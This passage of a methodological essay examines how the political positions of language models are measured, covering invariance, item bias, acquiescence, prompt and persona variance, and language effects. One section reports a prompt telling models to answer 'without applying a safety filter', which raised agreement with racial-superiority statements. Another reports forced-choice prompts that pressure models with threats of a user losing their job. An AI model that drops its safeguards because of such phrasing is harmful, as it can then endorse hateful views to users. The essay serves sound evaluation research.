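| Predict another behaviour, such as safety | However many dimensions best predict it in models left out of the fit |
| Find a model's view on abortion or immigration | A separate score for that issue, however many axes the main map has |

Data from a few dozen current models can usually support only one or two axes, because the sample contains few independent models and their answers are noisy. The models may well differ in many more ways, as they do on ownership, but a third or fourth axis estimated from such a sample would probably change with the next batch of releases. An analyst who needs more detail will learn more by adding items on one issue than by adding another axis.

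## Whether the axes mean the same for models as for people

A map can have the right number of axes and still misplace language models relative to voters. To put both groups on one scale, an analyst has to assume that each item relates to the axis in the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition *measurement invariance*. For respondents at the same position, the probability of each answer must not depend on their group:

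P(answer | θ, group) = P(answer | θ).

If the axes mean the same for models as for people, a voter and a model at the same position should be equally likely to support, for example, longer prison sentences. This condition fails if training has taught the model to avoid endorsing harsh treatment of anyone, because it will then support longer sentences less often than voters who otherwise share its politics.

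### Three levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test the condition in stages, with a straight-line version of the response formula:

answer = intercept + loading × θ + noise.

The *loading* corresponds to discrimination. The *intercept* is the average answer of a respondent at 0, so it corresponds to difficulty with the sign reversed.

| Level | What the groups share | What an analyst can compare |
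|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which axis | Whether both groups have, say, an economic axis and a social one |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Distances within each group, such as whether two models are further apart than two voters |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Positions across groups, such as whether a model is to the left of the average voter |

If a scale has metric but not scalar invariance, differences in scores can be compared between models and people but the scores themselves can't, just as a rise of five degrees is the same in Celsius and kelvins but a reading of 20 is not.

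Aldahoul and colleagues' claim that models are "strikingly liberal" compared with most voters requires scalar invariance. The full definition of invariance also requires equal noise. With yes/no items, noise affects metric invariance too, because the formula for discrimination divides by the spread of the noise. A model answering at temperature 0 has less noise than a person, so its answers can switch more sharply at the cutpoint.

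### One item that works differently

*Differential item functioning* (DIF) occurs when respondents at the same position answer an item differently because of their group. Suppose the statement "the state should execute murderers" has a discrimination of 2 and a cutpoint of 0 among voters, and agreeing is the right-wing answer. A voter at 0 agrees with probability 0.5. If the cutpoint among models is 1, a model at 0 agrees with probability F(2 × (0 − 1)) = 0.12. This gap of 38 percentage points is realistic, since *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found about the same average gap among the maths and knowledge questions it flagged when comparing models' answers in other languages with those in English.

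A few such items can shift a model's estimated position. Suppose a survey has 20 items, all with a discrimination of magnitude 2 and a cutpoint of 0 among voters. Six of them, on punishment, policing and war, have the same bias as the execution item. On average, a model at 0 gives the left-wing answer to seven of the other 14 items and 5.3 of these six, or 12.3 in total. An analyst who uses the voters' item properties would place the model at −½ ln(12.3/7.7) = −0.23. If voters' positions are normally distributed, centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, this estimate puts the model to the left of 59% of voters instead of exactly in the middle.

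A longer survey doesn't correct the error. With 200 items, 60 of them biased, the estimate is still −0.23, but the standard error falls from about 0.23 to 0.07, which makes the wrong estimate look reliable.

DIF can also affect an item's discrimination. In a personality test discussed in *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness among people, so that trait explained 36% of the variance in their answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

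Like the earlier comparison of moral rankings, this one is between differences among people and differences among runs of one model, here 100 runs of GPT-4. The item might still separate GPT-4 from other models.

### Testing for it

A difference in how often two groups agree with an item isn't by itself evidence of differential item functioning (DIF), because the groups may hold different positions. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same items in Chinese and English. It doesn't adjust for the underlying trait, so it rightly avoids calling the differences DIF.

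For projected models, a simple test is to add up each item's residuals across all models, rather than each model's residuals across all items as in the earlier check. Suppose the voters' item properties give each of ten models a 50% chance of agreeing with an item, but only one agrees. If the models are independent, that is 2.5 standard errors below expectation. If shared training makes them equivalent to three independent respondents, it is only 1.4, which could easily be chance. Testing each of 46 items at the usual 5% level will also flag two or three on average even if nothing is wrong.

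Another approach is to scale the groups separately and compare the item properties. Lewis and Tausanovitch show that this takes more than one shared item. Cutpoints convert from one scale to the other in the same way as positions, so a cutpoint *c*\* among models corresponds to a cutpoint *c* among voters through

*c* = δ₁ + δ₂*c*\*.

Some choice of δ₁ and δ₂ always makes the groups agree on a single item, but with several items the same δ₁ and δ₂ must work for all of them. If the voters' cutpoints on three items are −1, 0 and 1 and the models' are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, doubling the models' scale makes all three match. If the models' last cutpoint is −0.5 instead, no choice of δ₁ and δ₂ makes all three match. The formal test compares a scaling model that forces the shared items to be identical across groups with one that lets them differ. If the first fits much worse, that is evidence against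 invariance. Psychologists do much the same with loadings and intercepts, but they first check that the structure fits each group on its own.

These tests need many respondents in each group. One of the two data sets in which Lewis and Tausanovitch rejected invariance had 8,219 survey respondents and 629 elected officials, linked by 17 questions. There aren't 629 independent language models. Even an analyst who knew the exact positions of ten independent models, spread as widely as voters, would estimate the execution item's cutpoint with a standard error of about 0.4. If all ten were at −1.5 on the voters' scale and the cutpoint were 0, the standard error would be about 0.7, because nearly all of them would disagree with the statement. The analyst would also learn almost nothing from them about the item's discrimination, which can be estimated only from respondents at different positions.

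Analysts have to assume that some items are fair, however large the sample. In the 20-item example, the model was at 0 and six items were biased. A model at −1 would give the same answers, on average, if those six items were fair and the other 14 had cutpoints one unit further left. Analysts usually treat the items that agree with the majority as anchors, which is reasonable but can't be proved from the answers. If training shifts every item to the left by the same amount, no test can distinguish that from a left-wing position. The two may not differ at all for someone who uses "values" to mean patterns in answers.

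### Agreeing with both sides

*Acquiescence* is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Researchers detect it with *reversed items*, which are worded in the opposite direction from the others, such as "I am introverted" in a test of extraversion. On a five-point scale, the analyst converts an answer *s* on a reversed item to 6 − *s*, so that a high number means the same thing on every item. A consistent respondent should then have about the same average on both kinds of item. The difference between the averages measures acquiescence, so someone who answers 5 to everything gets 5 − 1 = 4.

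Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, applied this measure to a 50-item personality test. About a million people who had taken the test online averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, often agreeing with opposite descriptions of themselves. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is not statistically unusual, but the other two models scored well outside the normal human range.

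Newer models have largely lost this habit, at least on workplace questionnaires. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models answered as Lithuanian employees whose profiles they had been given. On average, they were only 0.24 human standard deviations more acquiescent than real employees. Claude Sonnet 5 was less acquiescent than people (−0.54), and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the most acquiescent (+1.26). But the models used the ends of the scale less than people and the midpoint more. On graded political items, that would make a model look more moderate, and reversed items wouldn't reveal this bias.

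Acquiescence matters for political maps when agreeing with most items counts towards the same side. Suppose it adds 1 to the log-odds of agreeing with every item, and the items again have cutpoints of 0 and discriminations of magnitude 2. A respondent at 0 is then placed at −0.5 if agreeing is always the left-wing answer, but stays at 0 if agreeing is left-wing on exactly half the items. Even a balanced questionnaire pulls other respondents slightly towards the centre, for example from −1 to −0.84.

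Reversed items also do not detect a tendency to give socially desirable answers. A model that agrees with "I am hard-working" and disagrees with "I am lazy" passes the check whether or not either answer describes its behaviour. Contreras cites a study in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more items, with a stronger effect in more capable models. If a model treats the liberal answer as the socially desirable one on most political items, this tendency will look like a liberal position.

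### Matching structures by chance

Sühr and Samadi's team also tested the configural level. They had the same three models answer a 60-item personality test as 100 different characters, each described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike". In people, the items form five groups, one for each trait. None of the models reproduced these groups. When the team tested a structure with three parts to each trait, GPT-4's comparative fit index was at most 0.55, against 0.90 for people and a target of 0.95. Because the models' answers had no acceptable structure, the team couldn't test loadings or intercepts. GPT-4's reliability was still at least 0.90, so high reliability doesn't show that a test has kept its structure.

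This is good evidence that the test didn't work on those models as it does on people, but it doesn't show that models lack stable traits. A hundred characters who differ in their hobbies may not differ much on the five traits, and a model has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. The three models also date from 2023.

Later models come closer to the human structure, but closeness can be misleading. A common measure is Tucker's φ, which compares the loadings in one group (λ) with those in the other (λ′):

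φ = Σλλ′ / √(Σλ² × Σλ′²).

Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, is 1 when the two groups' loadings are proportional, and researchers often treat 0.85 or more as a match. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 among people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 among models. The items' order is reversed, yet φ is 0.94 because all the loadings are positive and of similar size.

*Plausible but Not Valid* corrects for this by shuffling the item labels 500 times and recalculating φ each time:

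| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 with a usable result |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest φ, but the lower figure for work performance is much better evidence of a shared structure. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.856 on engagement, which passes the usual threshold, but didn't beat chance. This doesn't prove that the structures differ. If every item has nearly the same loading among people, shuffling the loadings barely changes φ, so even an exact match would be hard to distinguish from chance.

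Traits also overlapped more in the models' answers than in the employees'. On average, 67% of trait pairs within a questionnaire were too closely related to count as distinct for the models, compared with 33% for the employees. The general response habit that Plisiecki and colleagues found could cause this overlap.

### From personality and work to politics

The evidence so far comes from personality and workplace tests, and it applies only partly to politics. Political items may work better for models in one way, because a model can take a side on the minimum wage but doesn't go to parties or get tired at work. They may also work worse, because companies train models to be careful on particular topics, which shifts answers to some items and not others.

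The results for moral and social attitudes are mixed. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The scores correlated with one another roughly as theory predicts (in people, for instance, racism and sexism tend to go together), although they didn't match the models' behaviour. But correlations between total scores are a much weaker test than invariance, because a few biased items can shift every model's total without changing the correlations. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because they lacked a proper sample of models.

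Work cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that models playing survey respondents didn't reproduce the correlations between people's answers to the World Values Survey, even after further training. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, the simulated Europeans' opinions were also too strongly correlated. In both cases the models were imitating a population, so the results don't show how models answer without a persona. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) proposes self-correlation distance, a measure of whether a model's answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. Two common measures of similarity to human opinion can't detect this because they treat each question separately.

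The most direct political evidence is about people. If senators and voters fail the tests for sharing a scale, researchers need strong evidence before placing language models on the same scale as people.

People who call themselves "moderate" may mean different things by the word, and political scientists already have a way to correct for this. *Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* describes a method that adjusts where respondents place themselves based on where they place familiar parties and candidates. An analyst could ask language models for the same placements. That would help with self-described ideology, but not with a biased item about the death penalty.

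### Tests made for AI

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving AI systems human tests and develop new ones. A test's item properties are estimated on one population and may not hold for another. If a model's average score is similar to the human average, that is only weak evidence that they hold for the model. Human averages on the five personality traits are close to the middle of the scale, and a program that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the middle once the analyst flips the reversed items. To develop new tests, the researchers would start from the ways in which models differ and use experiments that are impossible with people, such as changing the training data and testing again.

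They acknowledge that this leaves open what a representative sample of models would be, and whether one model counts as an individual or a whole population of possible respondents. Invariance can also fail between models, for example if a developer has trained one of them heavily on the topic of some items.

A test that only models can take could not be used to compare them with voters, which is often the reason for making the map. The mismatch between statements and scenarios in Contreras's questionnaire also shows that writing new items does not guarantee a good test.

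Wachter and colleagues compromise by writing their 105 items for language models but taking the topics, such as welfare, gun rights and patriotism, from research on human ideology. Eight experts and peers reviewed the items. Their compromise seems the better approach for politics. A proposal to raise the minimum wage has the same content whoever answers, so researchers can keep the item and re-estimate its properties from models' answers.

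### What a map can say without invariance

A defender of these maps can reply that the maps only describe outputs. If a model gives liberal answers to 38 of 46 questions, that is a fact about its answers, whatever produced them. Lin (2027) supports part of this reply in *From Prompts to Constructs*, arguing that stronger claims require more evidence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues likewise accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models even when the benchmarks don't measure a trait such as intelligence.

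The reply works for claims about the answers themselves:

| Claim | What it requires | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Model A gave more left-wing answers to these questions than model B | The same items, prompt and scoring | Yes |
| The new version gave more left-wing answers than the old one | The same items, prompt and scoring | Yes |
| The model's answers match those of strong Democrats more often than those of strong Republicans | A count of matching answers | Yes, if the count shows it |
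| Model A is more left-wing than model B in general | Items that work the same way for both models, and a fair choice of topics | Only if other items agree |
| Two models are further apart than two groups of voters | Metric invariance between models and people | Not yet |
| The model is as liberal as strong Democrats | Scalar invariance between models and people | Not yet |

The finding by Aldahoul and colleagues is well supported if taken to mean that models' answers to these survey questions most resemble those of strong Democrats. It is doubtful as a basis for predicting what a model will say about a proposal that wasn't in the survey.

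An auditor can test that prediction by using half of the items to find voters and models with the same estimated position, then comparing their answers to the other half. If the models support each proposal in the second half about as often as those voters do, there is some reason to say that the two groups are equally liberal. If the groups differ mainly on guns and policing, the auditor can report those items separately.

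## How stable positions are across prompts, roles and languages

An auditor who matches a language model with voters at the same position assumes that the model would still be there if someone asked the questions differently. Researchers have checked this by changing one part of the procedure at a time, and each change tests something different:

| What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | How much of the position is chance |
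| The wording of the prompt | Whether the position depends on a phrasing the analyst could easily have written another way |
| The answer format | Whether the position carries over from picking an option to writing text |
| The language | Whether speakers of different languages get the same politics from the same product |
| The persona | How far an instruction can move the model |

It is a problem if a model's position shifts a lot when the prompt is reworded, because the map shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for an "opinion" or a "view". The same shift when the model is assigned a persona may only show that it follows instructions. A single "stability" figure that combines both kinds of shift would be hard to interpret.

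### Removing the forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass to language models, and ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. They then gave ten models the 62 statements and the list of answers, without insisting that they pick one. Four models never picked an answer, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an answer, the models emphasised in 95 that they couldn't express an opinion, argued both sides in 63, and refused outright in only six.

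The results also depended on how the prompt tried to force a choice. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to pick an option but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 almost never complied with any version.

The researchers then rephrased only the question that introduced each statement, in ten nearly identical ways. On a map whose axes run from −10 to 10, GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), and it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Mistral 7B moved about as far. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter, but each moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same map in 2020.

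These models are now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date. The experiment still shows why an analyst should estimate the effect of wording separately from random variation. All ten models ran at a temperature of 0, so repeating the same question would have made their answers look perfectly stable.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists have a method for this, called *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It divides the variation in scores into variance components, one for each source, and then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more items, prompts or repetitions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to use it when language models grade students' writing. Differences between models are a source of error in that setting, because the analyst wants to compare the students' texts. On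 a map of values the analyst wants to compare the models, so the error comes from prompts and items instead.

Suppose every model answers every item under every prompt. Four variance components affect how well the study can rank the models:

- *Model*: how much the models differ on average, across all prompts and items.
- *Model by prompt*: how much a particular wording moves one model relative to the others.
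- *Model by item*: how much a model's view on a particular item differs from its general position.
- *Residual*: everything else, including chance.

With *P* prompts and *I* items, the reliability of the models' average scores is

reliability = model / (model + model by prompt/*P* + model by item/*I* + residual/(*P* × *I*)).

A reliability of 1 means the scores contain no error. A reliability of 0.5 means that repeating the study with new prompts and items would produce positions that correlate with the original ones at about 0.5.

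Each error term shrinks only when the analyst adds more of whatever causes it. For example, take invented components of 0.30 for model, 0.20 for model by prompt, 2.0 for model by item and 3.0 for the residual:

| Items | Prompts | Answers per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.200 + 0.040 + 0.060 = 0.300 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.200 + 0.004 + 0.006 = 0.210 | 0.59 |
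| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.020 + 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.066 | 0.82 |

The last two studies require the same number of responses, but the one with ten prompts is much more reliable. With a single prompt, reliability cannot exceed 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, however many items the analyst adds. Asking the same 50 items ten times under one prompt would help even less, raising reliability to at most 0.55 even if all the residual variance were random.

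A long questionnaire with one prompt can also make the results look more precise than they are. An analyst can't estimate the model-by-prompt component from one prompt, so the usual standard error leaves it out. With 50 items, that standard error would be 0.32 when the true one is 0.55, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 74% of the time. With 500 items, it would do so only 33% of the time, because the interval shrinks while the error from the prompt stays the same.

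Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern in studies that use language models as judges. In applications to safety and ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of prompt and judge. The prompt was not always the largest source of variance. In the safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall estimate and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to identify the main sources of variance before spending the budget. For a political map based on free text, the pilot should vary the judges as well as the prompts.

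#### Choosing what to generalize over

The formula above is for ranking models. A prompt that moves every model left by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the formula doesn't count that shift as error. But the shift would change a comparison with voters, who never saw the prompt. Kishore gives a second coefficient that counts such common shifts as error. If the shifts from prompts had a variance of 0.15 in the example, reliability with 50 items and one prompt would fall from 0.50 to 0.40, before counting any similar shifts from the choice of items.

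The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the items as a sample from a larger pool. An auditor who cares only about these 50 questions can count the model-by-item component as part of what the position measures. This raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.57, but the result then applies only to those questions.

Prompts must all ask for the same thing if their answers are to be averaged. Kishore points out that a rewording that adds a new criterion is a different measurement instrument. Answers to "state your view" and "state your opinion" can reasonably be averaged, but "answer as a patriot" adds a criterion, so its answers can't be included.

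Prompts can share a bias, just as judges can. Kishore's simulated grades were biased toward longer texts, yet they were reliable and agreed well with human grades. Similarly, ten prompts that all force a choice can give nearly the same position for a model that would normally decline to choose.

### Persona against wording

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree completely about whether a political position belongs to the model or to the prompt.

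In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 personas, covering the economic left, the economic right, social libertarianism and social authoritarianism at three levels of intensity. Each persona was a paragraph or more of text in the system prompt, the instructions a company or developer gives a model before the user's first message. The personas addressed the model directly, with phrases such as "You believe". Each model answered 70 items ten times in each of 13 conditions (the 12 personas and a baseline with no persona), for a total of 63,700 responses.

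The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The model explained 2.5% and 0.7%, and differences in how the models responded to each persona explained a further 8% and 5%.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is the source of Barmettler's figure for the share of models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. In another part of the study, seven models answered three questionnaires without any persona, under ten wordings of the introductory prompt. Differences between models explained between 90% and 98% of the variance, and differences in wording explained less than 2%.

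The two studies are similar enough to compare directly. Both used a temperature of 0.7 and a 70-item questionnaire of the 8Values type, a popular online test. These are the results on its economic axis:

| | Sakhawat and colleagues | Bućan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied besides the model | Ten wordings | 12 personas and a baseline |
| Share explained by the model | 98.1% | 2.5% |
| Share explained by the wording or persona | 0.4% | 88.2% |
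| Remainder | 1.5% | 9.3% |

As Bućan and colleagues explain, the designs disagree about how much of the variance comes from the model because one holds the persona fixed and the other holds the wording fixed. For example, suppose the models' positions have a standard deviation of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, rewording adds a standard deviation of 1 point, and personas add 30. Ignoring other sources of variance, the model explains 25/(25 + 1) = 96% of the variance in a study of wording but 25/(25 + 900) = 3% in a study of personas, even though the models are the same.

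Within any one condition of the persona study, results differ only between models and between repeated runs. According to the published shares, these differences make up 11.8% of the total variance on the economic axis, of which 2.5 + 8.4 = 10.9 points come from the models. With the persona fixed, the model therefore explains about 92% of the remaining variance on the economic axis and about 84% on the society axis. The two studies agree closely when compared on the same measure.

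Bućan and colleagues concede that personas explain a large share of the variation partly because they wrote the personas to cover the whole map. They argue that the models' small share is not built in, since a model that resisted the personas would have shown up in the results. This is only partly right because the shares add up to 100%, so models can't explain more than 12% once personas explain 88%. Resistance would also have appeared mainly as a difference in how models respond to personas, and most of the variation between models was of this kind.

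The 2.5% means that the gap between two models is small compared with the gap between a revolutionary socialist and a hardline free-marketeer. The choice of model can still matter, and for someone using a chatbot with its default instructions, the 98% is more relevant.

#### How the models moved

Every model moved a long way, but by different amounts. On average, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview ended up 33 points from their baselines, and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 ended up 24 points away. The uncertainty intervals overlap too much to support an exact ranking. In checks on DeepSeek alone, a neutral persona of the same length as the extreme ones moved it by only 4 points, compared with 38 for the political personas, so prompt length can't explain the effect.

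The direction of the persona also mattered, but how much depends on the measure. This table gives the averages for the most extreme personas, in points on the same scale:

| Persona | Distance moved from the baseline | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Social libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Social authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

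The models moved further when pushed right than when pushed left, but six of the seven started on the economic left, so they had further to go in that direction. On the economic axis, they finished closer to the target when pushed left. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry comes from the models' starting points and doesn't show that they comply more with some instructions than others.

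The social results don't fit this explanation as well. Under the authoritarian persona, the models moved further and also finished closer to the target. A separate government axis, which runs from authority to liberty, shows the problem more clearly because the average baseline was 56, close to the middle. The authoritarian persona moved the models 50 points, about 89% of the way to the authority end, while the libertarian persona moved them 29 points, only about 67% of the way to the liberty end. Starting points can't account for this difference, so either the models followed the authoritarian instructions more fully or those instructions were more forceful.

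Stronger instructions sometimes had less effect. Five of the seven models scored less left-wing on economics under the most radical left-wing persona than under the intermediate one. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training might limit extreme answers, but they leave the cause open. Alternatively, models given the radical persona may have rejected moderate left-wing statements as too timid, which the scoring key would count as right-wing answers. The researchers have released every response, so someone could check which items reversed.

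The answer format probably exaggerated the movement. The models had to choose one of five labels, including a neutral one. Without a persona, they chose neutral 38% of the time on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Under the radical left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%. Some of Qwen's large movement therefore came from taking sides where it had been neutral, rather than from giving up an opposing view.

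### Wording, option order and compression

Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the introduction to a questionnaire, and the wordings they tested hardly changed the models' positions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) varied many features at once. They gave the Political Compass to eight small and medium-sized open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For each combination of model and persona, they drew 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, introductory text, order of the options and labels for the answers. They also tested three levels of *quantization*, a way of compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely.

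Language, instructions and answer format all noticeably affected a model's position. Language had one of the strongest effects, and the standard deviation across languages often reached 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to 10. A model's positions in two randomly chosen languages would typically differ by about one point. Quantization had the smallest effect, so an auditor can usually test a compressed copy of a large model without changing its position much.

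The order of the answer options can make a model appear to hold a political position it doesn't have. In the standard layout, a model that always picks the first option scores 4.36 on the social axis, which looks clearly authoritarian. To prevent this, Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, the labels attached to them, or both, and averaged the results. A model that chooses only by an answer's place in the list or its label then scores exactly zero.

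A position in the middle can mean that a model ignored the statements, just as a position in the middle of the map of Congress can mean that a member voted by coin toss. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, landed near the centre under every persona, and only 50% of its answers leaned in the expected direction, the same share that chance would produce. About 70% of Gemma 3 27B's answers without a persona leaned towards the libertarian left.

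#### Why a low temperature doesn't help

Debevc and colleagues split the total variance into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the averages of different prompts.

Lowering the temperature reduces the variance within a prompt, but for the larger models the total variance stayed about the same because the variance between prompts increased. For example, a model might give "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, and a small rewording might reverse these percentages. At a temperature of 1, the reversal barely changes the average answer, but at a temperature of 0 it flips the answer completely. An auditor who uses one prompt at a temperature of 0 will get the same position every time, but another auditor with a slightly different prompt may get a different one.

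#### From options to text

The researchers also had models write an answer in English before choosing an option. When Qwen models did this, their positions varied less between prompts, covering about half as much of the map, and moved about a third of a point to the economic left. Because the positions themselves shifted, the smaller spread isn't evidence of a more accurate estimate.

Models moved 1.9 points to the left and 1.5 points towards the libertarian end when they reasoned before answering instead of picking an option directly. The size of this shift is uncertain because the comparison uses only 12 matching prompts per model, but it is larger than the effect of any ordinary change in wording. It is also relevant to ordinary use, since most people read chatbots' written answers.

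#### A rewording that changes the question

One introductory text told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversations without a persona, this raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.3 steps on a four-step scale, and it had almost as large an effect on a statement about the advantages of a one-party state. The text also moved every tested version of the models 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end of the social axis.

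Kishore's rule about admissible prompts applies here because the added text tells the model to go along with whatever it reads, so the prompt no longer gets the model's own answer. An auditor should report the result separately, because it shows what a user could get the model to say. Averaging it with results from ordinary prompts would make the model's usual position look more authoritarian and less stable than it is.

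#### A persona that only half worked

When Debevc and colleagues asked for an authoritarian-left persona, the models moved left on economics but often failed to become more authoritarian. Without the smallest model, 74% of economic answers moved in the requested direction, compared with 48% of social answers. The models rarely refused, so refusals can't explain the failure.

The social axis itself may be the problem. Sakhawat and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 between the three questionnaires' economic axes. But the Political Compass's social axis barely correlated with another test's measure of authority (0.03), while it correlated at about 0.7 with that test's measure of cultural progressivism. Bućan and colleagues also tried an authoritarian-left persona, and every model stayed on the progressive side of their society axis. A model could therefore play a character who wants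 strict state control but holds progressive views on race, sex and crime, and its Political Compass score would barely reflect the character's authoritarianism.

### English, Spanish and French

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the forced-choice study mentioned earlier, tested five models on the Political Compass in English, Spanish and French, with no persona. GPT-3.5 moved the most. Its economic score rose from −5.7 in English to −0.9 in French, and its social score rose from −3.9 to 0.3. Qwen-2.5 moved by less than 0.7 on either axis. The models didn't all move in the same direction, so an auditor can't correct for French by adding the same constant to every model's scores.

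All five models stayed on the economic left in every language, but their order changed. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places in Spanish or French compared with English. If the rankings in two languages were unrelated, we would expect five swaps. This is weak evidence, because there were only five models and some were almost tied. On the economic axis, all four swaps between English and Spanish came from Mistral Large, which moved from furthest right in English to furthest left in Spanish.

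Such differences could come from the questionnaire's translation rather than the model. To check this, the researchers used a program to make new Spanish and French translations. With the official translations, 13 shifts had been robust, meaning they didn't depend on a few items. With the new ones, 12 of those 13 kept their direction and remained robust, so poor official translations can't explain the main result.

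Rewording within each language had more effect. The researchers translated each questionnaire into German and back, which changed most of the sentences slightly. With the reworded versions, GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. In English, the rewording appeared to move four of the models by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the economic axis, although the researchers ran the two versions in separate sessions. A second questionnaire also showed differences between languages, but for different models and sometimes in different directions. The study provides much stronger evidence that positions vary by language than that any particular language, such as French, shifts a model in a particular way.

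Other research cited by the study gives mixed results. Helwe and colleagues tested 15 models in 33 languages and found that changing the language moved positions about two and a half times as far as assigning a nationality. Weeber and colleagues found hardly any differences among five Western European languages, but they analysed only the six models out of 15 that passed their tests of robustness. Models that keep their answers when a question is reworded are probably also more likely to keep them when it is translated, so that result may not apply to the other nine.

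An auditor should report a separate position for each language that matters to users. Most people talk to a chatbot in one language, so an average over English, Spanish and French describes behavior that few users encounter.

### Comparing noise with differences between models

A movement of one point matters more when the models are close together. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared such movements with the distances between models, for each model and question. They used ten questions from surveys of human values, on topics such as religion, abortion and trust. These questions define a well-known map of countries, with one axis from traditional to secular values and another from survival to self-expression. Twelve models answered under 30 prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of an ordinary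 person. The models also answered one of the prompts ten times.

For each model and question, the researchers calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation over repetitions + standard deviation over prompts) / standard deviation between models.

The noise in a single answer was larger than the typical difference between models (a ratio above 1) for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers, or 42%. The highest ratio was 5.56. Larger models weren't always more reliable. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

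The 42% figure is probably somewhat too high. The variances of independent sources of noise add, so two sources with standard deviations of 0.6 each give a total standard deviation of 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad instead add the standard deviations to get 1.2, which they describe as a deliberate upper bound. For the GPT models, they also measured variation between prompts at a temperature above 0, so some of the chance variation is counted twice in the ratio.

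The ratio also describes a single answer, while a map usually averages many. If the noise is different for each question and prompt, averaging removes most of it. Tone is a more serious problem because it can shift many answers in the same direction. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, similar to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.1.

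A question can have a low ratio even when one model is very sensitive to wording. The question about whether homosexuality is justifiable had one of the lower typical ratios because several models always gave the highest score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one under 25 of the other 29 prompts. A buyer considering Claude Sonnet 4.6 would need that model's own figures, since the group average would be misleading.

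Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out questions with a ratio above 1 when interpreting a model's culture. In their data, this would remove four of the ten questions for a typical model. It would also remove different questions for different models, so their positions would no longer be comparable. Many of the unreliable questions cover divisive subjects such as abortion and national pride, which an auditor may care about most. Asking those questions under more prompts seems better than dropping them.

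### Positions as distributions

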